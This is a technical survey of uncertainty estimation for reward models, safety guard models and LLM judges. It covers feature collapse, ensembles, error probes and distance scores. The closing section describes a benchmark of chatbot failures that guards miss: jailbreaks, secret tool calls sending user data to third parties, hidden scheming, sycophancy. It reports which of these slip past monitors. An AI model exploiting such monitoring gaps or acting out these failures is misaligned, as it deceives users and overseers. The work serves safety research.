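Suppose a guard's inputs have two coordinates, the label depends only on the first, and one layer multiplies the second by a number $c$. The guard can fit the training labels equally well with $c = 1$ or $c = 0$. If the second coordinate varies in the training data without affecting the label, setting $c = 0$ helps, because it stops that coordinate from adding noise to the predictions. With $c = 0$, a new input at $(3, 50)$ has the embedding $(3, 0)$. If the familiar unsafe conversations cluster there, the new input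 looks typical.

In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) demonstrated feature collapse with a network that separates two clusters of points in a plane. Without constraints, the network squeezed the plane onto a single line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

They also found a more direct cause in deep kernel learning, which trains a network together with a Gaussian-process head. Once the model fits the labels, the main term left in the training objective is a penalty, $\log|K + \sigma^2 I|$, where $K$ holds the similarities between training embeddings and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For two embeddings with similarity $k$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the penalty is $\log(1.01^2 - k^2)$. It falls from 0.02 when the embeddings are unrelated to −3.9 when they coincide, so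 training pulls embeddings together. The usual objective for a reward model with a linear head has no such term, so the argument for reward models is only that nothing in the objective preserves differences irrelevant to the preference.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used the classifiers' uncertainty to detect photographs of house numbers. One deep-kernel method had an AUROC of 0.498 without constraints and 0.959 with them. Its accuracy on ordinary test images rose only from 93.6% to 95.7%, so it would have been hard to tell from accuracy that the unconstrained model's uncertainty was useless. The constrained model also had a different network design, so the constraints may not explain the whole improvement. With the same two designs, a second method's AUROC rose only from 0.876 to 0.958, which suggests that the severity of collapse depends heavily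 on the details of training.

An LLM classifier starts with an advantage over these image models, because predicting the next token requires it to represent many differences between texts. Fine-tuning does not necessarily erase those differences. In Liu, Zhan and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning LLaMA-7B improved the detection of new kinds of banking and travel requests. But those models learned to identify many kinds of request, so they had to keep many distinctions. A guard model with two labels or a reward model with one score needs far fewer, so collapse could go further. Researchers have since reported collapse in guard models.

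### Networks that preserve distance

The standard remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much a network may shrink or stretch distances. For a network $f$,

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d_F\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1, x_2)$$

where $d_I$ is a distance between inputs and $d_F$ a distance between embeddings. The lower limit prevents collapse. If $K_L = 0.5$, two inputs 50 units apart have embeddings at least 25 units apart. The upper limit keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the embedding, which would make the classifier generalize poorly.

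*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) introduced DUQ, which estimates uncertainty from the distance to the nearest class centre. During training, it penalizes the network for responding too little or too much to small changes in the input. On a two-dimensional problem, its uncertainty estimates were much worse without the penalty or with a one-sided penalty. DUQ was hard to scale up. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100 and blamed noisy class centres. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes similar trouble on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but attributes it to the penalty.

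Most later methods use spectral normalization, which Xu and colleagues also apply to one layer of their preference model. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, credits it with preventing feature collapse. This claim is too strong, because spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch the distances between inputs but not how much it can shrink them. For example, a matrix that keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second has a spectral norm of 1, so it satisfies the limit even though it maps inputs that differ only in the second coordinate to the same point.

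Residual connections protect distances from shrinking too far only if the correction each block adds changes by less than the block's input does. If the two can change equally, the changes could cancel. Van Amersfoort and colleagues let the correction change by up to 3 times as much as the input, the lowest limit that didn't noticeably hurt accuracy, so their network has no guaranteed lower bound on distances. They acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates aren't guaranteed, and that the steps that reduce an image's resolution don't preserve distances.

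*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that these constraints reduce collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraints improved OOD detection on simple tasks but made no significant difference on harder ones. The paper also tested training the network to reconstruct its input from the embedding, but some features still collapsed completely. Reversible networks can guarantee a lower bound, but they need much more memory and can be hard to train.

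When the constraints work, a simple score may be enough. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fitted a normal distribution to each class's embeddings. Their method, DDU, treats an embedding with low density under these distributions as unfamiliar. It resembles the Mahalanobis score but gives each class its own covariance matrix. When used with a CIFAR-10 classifier to detect images of house numbers, DDU had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.944 for the softmax entropy of an ordinary classifier. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which look more like the training data, the AUROCs were 0.913, 0.921 and 0.894 respectively.

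### Preserving differences that do not matter

Postels and colleagues tested whether such scores also find errors. They applied blur, noise and other corruptions at several strengths to images, and simulated driving scenes in which the light faded and rain set in. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones. In the driving scenes, each pixel counts as a prediction.

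| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |

DDU did worse than the classifier's own softmax probabilities on all three, and in the driving scenes it was slightly worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues suggest that embeddings contain a lot of information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct, and a density score responds to all of it. SNGP, the method with a Gaussian-process head, did better, and it takes its uncertainty from the predictions themselves.

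Collapse may hide an unfamiliar input because the network discards the differences that set it apart. Constraining the network to preserve differences is meant to prevent this, but the network may then flag inputs for differences that don't affect the verdict. Making the constraint stronger did not reliably improve error detection for DUQ, SNGP or DDU.

### Limits in a pretrained transformer

All these remedies change how the network is trained, but developers of reward models and guards usually start from an LLM that someone else trained without these remedies. Rescaling the LLM's weights afterwards would change what it computes.

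The architecture is also a poor fit, because most current LLMs repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard length. This turns $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ into the same vector, so no positive $K_L$ can hold for such a step on its own. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, which covers only the vectors that actual texts produce.

It is also unclear which distance between texts the network should preserve. "Always mix these two cleaners" and "Never mix these two cleaners" differ by one word. Translating either into Swahili changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. A network that preserved word-by-word distances would put the opposite instructions close together and the translation far from its original. Postels and colleagues make a similar objection about distances between images.

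Still, spectral normalization did help Liu, Lin and colleagues detect out-of-scope requests with BERT, a much smaller language model.

### Gleave and Irving's experiment

The best-known negative result on reward models comes from Gleave and Irving, who asked in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (March 2022) whether ensembles could reduce the number of human comparisons needed for training. They started from pretrained language models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For each ensemble member, they copied the pretrained weights, replaced the final layer with a randomly initialized linear layer and fine-tuned the whole network. Each member trained on its own random half of the comparisons, with each comparison counted twice.

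The data were human comparisons of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, with 92,858 comparisons for training and 50,719 for testing. The task was hard for models of this size. Even when trained on all the data, single reward models agreed with the human labels only 61% to 65% of the time.

The first experiment tested active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that humans label. The 417-million-parameter model could request 4,096 labels. For each request, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one. Gleave and Irving tried four rules:

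- pick at random;
- pick the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%;
- choose one ensemble member at random and pick the comparison with the summary it scores highest;
- pick the comparison on which the members' probabilities vary most.

None of the other rules was significantly more accurate than random choice on Reddit posts or on news articles, which the model had not seen in training.

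One possible reason was that the uncertainty estimates were poor. The rules might also have used good estimates badly, or all the comparisons might have been about equally informative. To test the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on the full dataset and used it to label the training data for new ensembles. They then knew the exact probability behind every label, so they could measure a model's error without the noise in human judgements.

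The Spearman correlation between this error and the members' disagreement was 0.25 with three members and reached 0.36 with 42. Squaring 0.36 gives about 0.13, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error. The correlation rose modestly with model size. Giving the members different training samples made no significant difference.

"Error" here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ensemble's probabilities and the oracle's, which doesn't measure whether the verdict is wrong. If the oracle gives the first summary a 60% chance of winning and the ensemble gives it 90%, the divergence is 0.23 even though both pick the same winner. With probabilities of 55% and 45%, they pick different winners, but the divergence is only 0.02. The experiment therefore doesn't directly show how well disagreement detects wrong verdicts.

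The ensemble's probabilities were still fairly well calibrated. A probability near 50% usually meant that the verdict was unreliable, but it could not show whether more data would help.

### What a shared pretrained model explains

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. If, for example, five members' errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the variance among the members is 0.2 on average, but the error of their mean has a variance of 0.84. Most of the error is common to all five, so their disagreement does not reflect it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about reward-model ensembles, which can average out independent errors but not shared ones.

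Gleave and Irving did not test this explanation. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) came closer by comparing ensembles of separately pretrained models with ensembles fine-tuned from a single pretrained model. Separate pretraining made the members more diverse and the ensemble better at generalizing, which fits the explanation. But all the members still gave high scores to many responses that were not good ("reward hacks"), so a shared pretrained model is only part of the problem.

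The result may not extend to single-model scores, even though they depend on the same pretrained features, because an ensemble and a distance score can fail separately. Suppose all the members misjudge a pair of Swahili answers in the same way because they started with the same weights. Their disagreement is low, but each member might still place the pair far from its training embeddings, and a distance score would then flag it. If the shared features instead make the pair look like familiar English answers, both methods miss the error. Gleave and Irving's data can't distinguish these cases because they measured no distances. Their result is good evidence against relying on ensembles fine-tuned from one small model, at least for judging summaries, but only argument supports extending it to final-layer scores.

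### Evidence from larger models

*RewardUQ* provides some evidence at a larger scale, with models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It counts a verdict as confident if the score intervals of the two responses don't overlap, and it ranks methods by a measure that rewards confidence in correct verdicts and penalizes confidence in wrong ones. A single Bayesian linear head, which uses the confidence width, performed best in most but not all settings.

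Methods that kept the embedding fixed did much better with models already trained on about 26 million preference comparisons than with general-purpose models. With general-purpose models, they did worse than methods that also fine-tuned the layers beneath the head. We would expect the opposite if training on preferences mainly destroyed the information needed to estimate uncertainty, so these results are evidence against the broadest version of the sceptical view. They are not decisive, because the ranking measure also rewards accuracy, which better embeddings improve, and because fewer of the test inputs may be unfamiliar to a model trained on 26 million comparisons. Gains also diminished as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

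*RewardUQ* did not test active learning, where recent results are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a selection rule for direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The rule struggled to improve on random selection, but it relied on the chatbot's own uncertainty and on differences between reward scores, not on an ensemble.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports gains from choosing which comparisons to train a reward head on. The resulting reward models picked better responses from sets of eight, as judged by two other reward models. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studied models that grade individual reasoning steps and found that disagreement among heads on a shared LLM and uncertainty in the predicted probability complemented each other.

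These experiments differ from Gleave and Irving's in task, selection rule and training method, so neither the gains nor the failures count as replications. None of them repeats the oracle test, which would show whether disagreement correlates more strongly with error in larger models.

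## The case for learning to predict errors from hidden states

Ensembles, distances and confidence widths detect errors indirectly, by estimating where a classifier lacks training data. A developer can instead collect wrong verdicts and train a small model, called an error probe, to recognize them. This only requires that hidden states differ in some learnable way between right and wrong verdicts. Unfamiliar inputs don't need to have unusual embeddings, and the classifier doesn't need to misjudge them more often.

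### Fitting an error probe

The developer starts with a few thousand inputs that have trusted labels and runs the classifier on each. For each input, the software records whether the verdict was right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$) and saves $h_\ell$, the last token's vector after layer $\ell$. The probe is a linear model with its own weights $u$ and constant $c$, and training minimizes the Brier loss:

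$$q = u^\top h_\ell + c, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

The developer fits one probe for each candidate layer, without changing the classifier, and keeps the probe that does best on separate validation verdicts.

The Brier loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are accurate. If the classifier is right on 80% of a group of similar inputs, and $q$ is the predicted probability that it is right, the average loss for that group is $0.8(1-q)^2 + 0.2q^2$, which is smallest at $q = 0.8$.

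A probe can use information that the head doesn't use. Suppose a guard model's head has weights $(1, 0)$, and the second coordinate of the hidden state, $h_2$, is 0 for English conversations and 1 for Swahili ones. If the guard is right on 95% of the English conversations and 60% of the Swahili ones, a probe can learn $q = 0.95 - 0.35h_2$, where $q$ is the estimated probability that the guard is right. The head gives $h_2$ zero weight, so its own confidence would be the same for both languages.

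Linear probes can also miss errors the guard makes when its confidence is low. The same guard may be almost always right at $(3, 0)$, where it confidently answers "unsafe", and at $(-3, 0)$, where it confidently answers "safe", but often wrong near $(0, 0)$. No linear function is high at both ends and low in the middle, so a linear probe on the final layer can't reproduce the guard's own confidence unless some other coordinate encodes it. Fitting a separate probe for each verdict would solve this.

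### Calibrated confidence for LLM judges

Radharapu and colleagues fitted error probes to eight LLM judges that reason before giving a verdict. The judges included Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen 32B, and versions of these three fine-tuned for judging. Each probe learned from 4,000 verdicts, half from PPE Correctness, which has pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions, and half from PPE Preference, which records human choices between chatbot answers. For PPE Preference, a verdict counts as wrong if it disagrees with the human choice, so the probe also learns to predict errors where people disagree, and its output doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

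The probe was compared with the judge's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, and with the agreement among ten sampled verdicts. Sampling takes about ten times as much computation, because the judge has to write out its reasoning for each verdict. The table gives the Kuiper statistic for the Llama 70B judge (lower is better).

| Benchmark | Probe | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
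| PPE Correctness | 0.017 | 0.135 | 0.211 |
| PPE Preference | 0.040 | 0.123 | 0.231 |
| JudgeBench (not in training) | 0.062 | 0.152 | 0.231 |
| RewardBench (not in training) | 0.065 | 0.035 | 0.039 |

The probe is much better calibrated on three of the four benchmarks, but that doesn't mean it is better at finding errors. On JudgeBench, the 70B judge's probe had an AUROC for error of 0.581, compared with 0.580 for stated confidence. The best probe, for Qwen 32B, scored 0.712, compared with 0.692 for stated confidence. For these judges, the probe's main advantage is that it gives more accurate probabilities, since it ranks verdicts by their likelihood of error only slightly better.

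### Easy data or new data?

Radharapu and colleagues attribute the probe's poor result on RewardBench to its caution. Judges do well on this benchmark, so their overconfidence looks like good calibration, while the probe's more moderate estimates are too low.

Easy data doesn't seem to fully explain the probe's poor result on RewardBench, because the probe does better on mathematics questions that are slightly easier. The Qwen 32B judge is right on 93.8% of RewardBench and 95.6% of the mathematics questions in PPE Correctness. Its probe has a Kuiper statistic of 0.092 on RewardBench, compared with 0.023 for stated confidence, but both score 0.034 on the mathematics questions. The probe's training data included similar mathematics questions, which may explain the difference.

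We can compare these figures with a probe that ignores its input. If it always gives confidence $s$ and the judge is right with frequency $a$, the weighted Kuiper statistic is about $s\,|a - s|$. Qwen's accuracy on the training sources averages about 72%, so a constant probe would get 0.17 on the mathematics questions and 0.15 on RewardBench. The real probe removes about four fifths of that error on the familiar questions, but only two fifths on RewardBench. For the Llama 8B judge, a constant confidence of 57% would get about 0.10 on RewardBench, and the real probe got 0.120. RewardBench is not especially easy for that judge, which is right only 74% of the time there. On a new benchmark, the probes' confidence scores seem to stay too close to the accuracy seen in training.

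The RewardBench result also depends on the loss used to train the probe. In a separate comparison on the 70B judge, replacing the Brier loss with cross-entropy improved the Kuiper statistic on RewardBench from 0.117 to 0.037 but worsened it on JudgeBench from 0.055 to 0.190. This fits part of the original explanation, since a more confident probe would score better where the judge is usually right and worse elsewhere.

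### What the probe picks up

Radharapu and colleagues prompted the judges to express any uncertainty before the verdict, partly so that the probe could use it. The hidden state at the last token comes after these hedges and may simply summarize them. The probe's small advantage in AUROC over stated confidence is consistent with this.

The best layers were also near the middle of the network, at layer 32 of 80 for the 70B models and layer 16 of 32 for the 8B models. These results therefore support reading hidden states in general more than using the final-layer embedding in particular.

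*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested whether hidden states contain information beyond what the judge reports, by predicting whether a judge would change its preferred answer when the two answers swapped places. For all four judges, a linear probe on the hidden state just before the verdict predicted this better than a baseline that used the judge's stated confidence, the scores of the two verdict tokens, the answers' lengths and the judge's first choice. The probe's AUROC was higher by 0.062 to 0.113. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.850, compared with 0.776 for the baseline. Flips are only a rough sign of error, however, since the judges were right on 60–69% of the pairs where their choice was stable and 47–51% of those where it flipped.

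In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found stronger evidence that a judge's hidden states can contain the right answer when its verdict is wrong. They used LLMBar, an adversarial benchmark in which the worse answer looks better. Even with verdicts averaged over both answer orders, 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time on average. A probe trained to predict the human label from the same judges' hidden states was right 84.6% of the time.

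Much of that gain came from surface features. The shorter answer is usually better on this benchmark, and always picking it gives 79.9% accuracy. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, still well above the 50.7% it got with shuffled labels. On JudgeBench, where length is only weakly related to quality, the probe's accuracy was 54.8% and the order-averaged verdict's was 54.5%. Hidden states therefore help most when a known bias distorts the verdict.

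A probe may also learn whether the model judges an answer to be correct, instead of whether it is correct. Usually the two agree, so training labels can't separate them. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases where they conflict. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and films, then judged whether each answer was correct. Lu computed the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers in one subject and used it to score answers in the other. In all eight tests, wrong answers that the model had judged correct tended to score above right answers that it had judged wrong.

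Lu selected these cases because they showed the conflict, so they don't show how often it occurs, and the answers were not judgements of other texts. But if judges behave the same way, an error probe would miss the confident mistakes that a developer most wants to catch.

### Hedging in the answer being scored

A different kind of probe can look similar because it also concerns uncertainty and uses a reward model's final-layer embedding. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, studied how five reward models treat answers that express doubt. They paired plain answers with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The difference between the two groups' average embeddings, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ for hedging. They then removed that direction before the head computed the score:

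$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

with $\alpha = 1$ for complete removal. Before this change, adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The change reduced the penalty for hedging, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

This probe measures how tentative the answer sounds, not whether the reward model's score is reliable. It was built without labels for right and wrong scores. A reward model can confidently and correctly score a tentative answer, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think vinegar removes limescale", and it can badly misjudge a blunt one.

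Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to correct answers and checked whether each reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it could answer. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation between preferring higher confidence and being able to answer from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing a bias towards confident wording can therefore also remove useful information about which questions the reward model can answer.

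### Retraining the head to predict errors

Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues (2025), in *AdUE*, trained an error predictor on the same vector that the classifier's head uses. They fine-tuned a language model to classify text, froze it, copied its head and trained the copy to predict whether the original label was wrong. If the copy gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$, its uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_k e^{\lambda p_k}$$

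With $\lambda = 100$, $U$ is a smooth version of one minus the highest probability. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give $U = 0.10$, and two probabilities of 0.5 give $U = 0.49$. $U$ is low when either label has a high probability, so it avoids the limitation of a purely linear probe.

Fitting a new head can easily overfit, so the training objective has two further terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (U_i - U_i^{\text{softmax}})^2 + \beta\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

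The first term is the cross-entropy for predicting errors. The second keeps $U$ close to the uncertainty from the original softmax, and the third keeps the new head's weights $\theta$ close to the original weights $\theta_0$. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors by LLaMA-2-7B.

| Score | Hate speech (2 labels) | Newsgroup topics (20 labels) | Film reviews (5 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 0.767 | 0.863 | 0.595 |
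| AdUE | 0.772 | 0.884 | 0.617 |
| Linear error head with random starting weights | 0.673 | 0.748 | 0.541 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.514 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.534 |

Across four models and five datasets, AdUE never had a lower average AUROC than the softmax, but its gain averaged 0.009 and never exceeded 0.022. A linear error head with random starting weights did worse than the softmax in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. Most of AdUE's ability to find errors therefore comes from the original head's confidence, and training on labelled errors adds a small correction.

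The gain may be small partly because the new head learns from errors on the classifier's training data. A fine-tuned classifier makes fewer mistakes on that data than on new text, and the mistakes may be of a different kind. Training the head on labelled verdicts on new examples might improve the results, but Zabolotnyi and colleagues did not test this.

### Learning which distances matter

Error labels can also improve distance scores. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, used distance scores to predict the quality of LLM-generated answers. They computed the Mahalanobis distance of every token in an answer at every layer, then averaged over the tokens to get one distance per layer. Because these averages are strongly correlated, they reduced them to ten components.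 They then added the probability of the whole answer and fitted a linear regression to answer quality.

Vazhentsev and colleagues used the labels twice. They estimated each layer's mean and covariance only from good answers, so the distance measures departure from them instead of from all the training text. They then fitted the regression to the labels of separate examples, because the examples used to estimate the covariance have misleadingly small distances. The regression can give a layer's distance a negative weight, so it can correct a distance that tends to be larger for good answers than for bad ones.

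On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, this method, using the relative version of the distance, had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.816 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.405 for the answer's probability alone and 0.481 for a small neural network trained on the hidden state of a middle layer. On the science questions in SciQ, the method did slightly worse than probability alone (0.542 versus 0.582). A single distance for each answer, computed from the average of its token embeddings, was usually no better than random. Computing a distance for each token and then averaging the distances worked better on most datasets, and estimating the mean and covariance only from good answers raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of them. The supervised method added 5–8% to the running time, whereas the sampling methods added at least 315%.

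These experiments concern generated answers, and only MMLU's single-letter answers closely resemble a judge's verdict. The experiments still show that labelled errors can make a distance score more useful.

### New kinds of input

Supporters of distance scores can object that an error probe needs labels and learns only the kinds of error in its sample. If the guard's labelled verdicts were all on English conversations, the Swahili coordinate would be 0 in every example. A penalty on large weights would then set the probe's weight on that coordinate to zero, and every Swahili verdict would get a confidence of 0.95. A distance score could flag Swahili conversations without needing labels for them, as long as the embedding still distinguishes the languages.

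Tests on unseen benchmarks partly answer the objection. Radharapu and colleagues tested eight probes on JudgeBench, and all were better calibrated than stated confidence, although JudgeBench's knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks resemble much of the probes' training data. Shaik and colleagues trained probes on JudgeBench to predict position flips, then applied them unchanged to MT-Bench. The AUROCs there were 0.685 to 0.853, about as high as on JudgeBench.

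*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the objection, because it tests whether a probe can still distinguish wrong verdicts from right ones on new data. Two models judged whether their own programs were correct, and running the programs showed whether the verdicts were right. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries). The table gives AUROCs for a linear probe and for the probability of the verdict token ("confidence").

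| Trained on → tested on | Qwen3-Coder probe | Qwen3-Coder confidence | gpt-oss probe | gpt-oss confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench → same | 0.699 | 0.672 | 0.829 | 0.569 |
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.480 | 0.552 | 0.478 | 0.598 |
| BigCodeBench → same | 0.639 | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.597 |
| BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.516 | 0.669 | 0.476 | 0.544 |
| One programming language → same | 0.761 | 0.644 | 0.774 | 0.542 |
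| One programming language → another | 0.668 | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.536 |

The probes lost their advantage completely when tested on a different benchmark from the one they were trained on. The clearest evidence is from Qwen3-Coder, whose probes did well on the benchmark they were trained on but were close to guessing on the other. The drop for gpt-oss, from 0.829 to 0.478, looks larger, but even a probe trained on the new benchmark, BigCodeBench, scored only 0.507 on it, so BigCodeBench may have been hard for any linear probe. Switching programming languages hurt the probes less, and they still beat confidence on average.

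Much of the signal that did transfer reflected which problems are hard. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on programs for the same problem, Qwen3-Coder's probe had an AUROC of about 0.62 in a new language. Such a probe is more useful for choosing which problems to check than for finding the misjudged program among several attempts at one problem.

Probes may transfer poorly because they have too many weights for their data. Hidden states in the Llama 70B judge have 8,192 coordinates, about twice the number of verdicts that Radharapu and colleagues used for training, so a probe can fit patterns specific to one benchmark. Campos and colleagues restricted the probe to six directions, chosen because swapping them between two inputs also swapped the judge's verdicts. On a new programming language, this raised the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder from 0.668 to 0.728, while six random directions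 gave 0.48 to 0.61. The method did not fix the transfer from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, and it gave no significant advantage for gpt-oss.

Probes for errors in a model's own answers also improved with better-chosen features. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) reduced the hidden state of Gemma 3 4B from 2,560 features to 250 and raised the probe's AUROC on medical questions by 0.06, to 0.69. Fewer weights are not always better, though, as small non-linear probes trained on TriviaQA beat conventional ones in five of six tests on other datasets in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026).

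Distances may transfer better to new datasets than the raw coordinates of a hidden state. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained their predictors on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. On MMLU, the prediction-rejection ratio of the neural network on the hidden state fell from 0.481 to −0.097, which is worse than random rejection. The ratio for the regression on distances and probability fell only from 0.816 to 0.681. On TruthfulQA, however, the regression's ratio fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 for the answer's probability alone.

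A developer can also label some of the new inputs. On most of Vazhentsev and colleagues' datasets, 200 to 500 labelled answers worked almost as well as several thousand. This makes an error probe practical when a developer knows the inputs have changed and can get reliable labels for them, but it offers no protection before then.

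## Whether unfamiliarity shows in the final layer: the test on safety classifiers

A distance score can flag failures that nobody has labelled yet, but only if their embeddings in the classifier's final layer are unusual. Feng and colleagues tested this on guard models. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), contains seven kinds of chatbot failure that were not in the guard models' training data.

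### Seven kinds of unfamiliar failure

The guards learned from 85,164 conversations. The prompts came from a public collection of requests to a chatbot, and an LLM wrote the answers, some of them deliberately harmful. Each guard is a pretrained LLM with a classification head at the last token. The seven failures are:

- jailbreaks, in which the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it or presenting it as fiction;
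- missing tools, in which the chatbot calls a software tool that doesn't exist or reports that a failed call succeeded;
- hidden tool calls, in which the chatbot secretly does something extra, such as sending the user's data to a third party;
- insecure code, in which the chatbot writes a program with a security hole;
- scheming, in which the chatbot's written reasoning contains a harmful aim and a plan to hide it;
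- extreme sycophancy, in which the chatbot flatters the user and endorses whatever the user believes;
- controlling answers, which subtly push the user towards self-damaging actions.

The prompts in the first four sets are unlike those in training. In the last three, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and only the answers are new.

To check that the failures were new, Feng and colleagues had an LLM judge search samples of the guards' training data for each failure's defining feature. For four of the seven failures, fewer than 1% of the training conversations matched. Controlling answers had the highest match rate, at 7.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute most matches to mistakes by the judge, but a guard without a distance score also caught 82.7% of the controlling answers, so this set is probably the most familiar of the seven. The test conversations overlap heavily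 with the training conversations in length and reading level, so a detector can't do well just by measuring length.

### Adding a distance to the guard's score

Feng and colleagues took the guard's final-layer embedding at the last token and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the embeddings of safe training conversations. They then added a multiple of this distance $d$ to the guard's own score:

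$$S = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda d$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so no unfamiliar data influenced the choice. They set each method's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The safe test set has 2,160 conversations, so each threshold depends on about 22 of them.

They also tried two other scores, the highest score from an ensemble of five guards and perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. They fine-tuned a second LLM on the safe conversations so that unusual conversations would have high perplexity. The table gives the percentage of unsafe conversations caught by guards built on Gemma 2 9B.

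| Test set | Guard alone | Five guards | Guard + distance | Guard + distance + perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8 | 90.3 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 48.4 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 28.8 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
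| Controlling | 82.7 | 80.4 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 37.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average without familiar unsafe | 31.3 | 29.5 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

Feng and colleagues report averages over all eight sets, including the familiar one. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the guard catches 31.3% of failures, and the distance raises this to 38.1%.

Jailbreaks and scheming account for about 60% of that gain. On the two tool-call sets and insecure code, recall stays below 10%. Adding perplexity lowers recall on these three sets, although it raises the average slightly. Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity is an average over tokens. It therefore picks up a flattering answer, which is odd throughout, more easily than a false report about a tool, which may involve only a few odd tokens in a long conversation.

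The distance also helped the guards built on five other models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Across all six models, it raised the eight-set average by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points. Adding perplexity helped less reliably and lowered the average for the two largest models. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both scores caught 36.7% of failures, slightly more than the 36.0% caught by a 32-billion-parameter guard with neither score.

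More varied training data can help much more than this. For each failure, Feng and colleagues trained a guard on the original data plus the other six test sets. With Gemma 2 9B, these guards caught 51.8% of the held-out failures on average, without any distance score. Recall on hidden tool calls rose from 2.8% to 40.7%.

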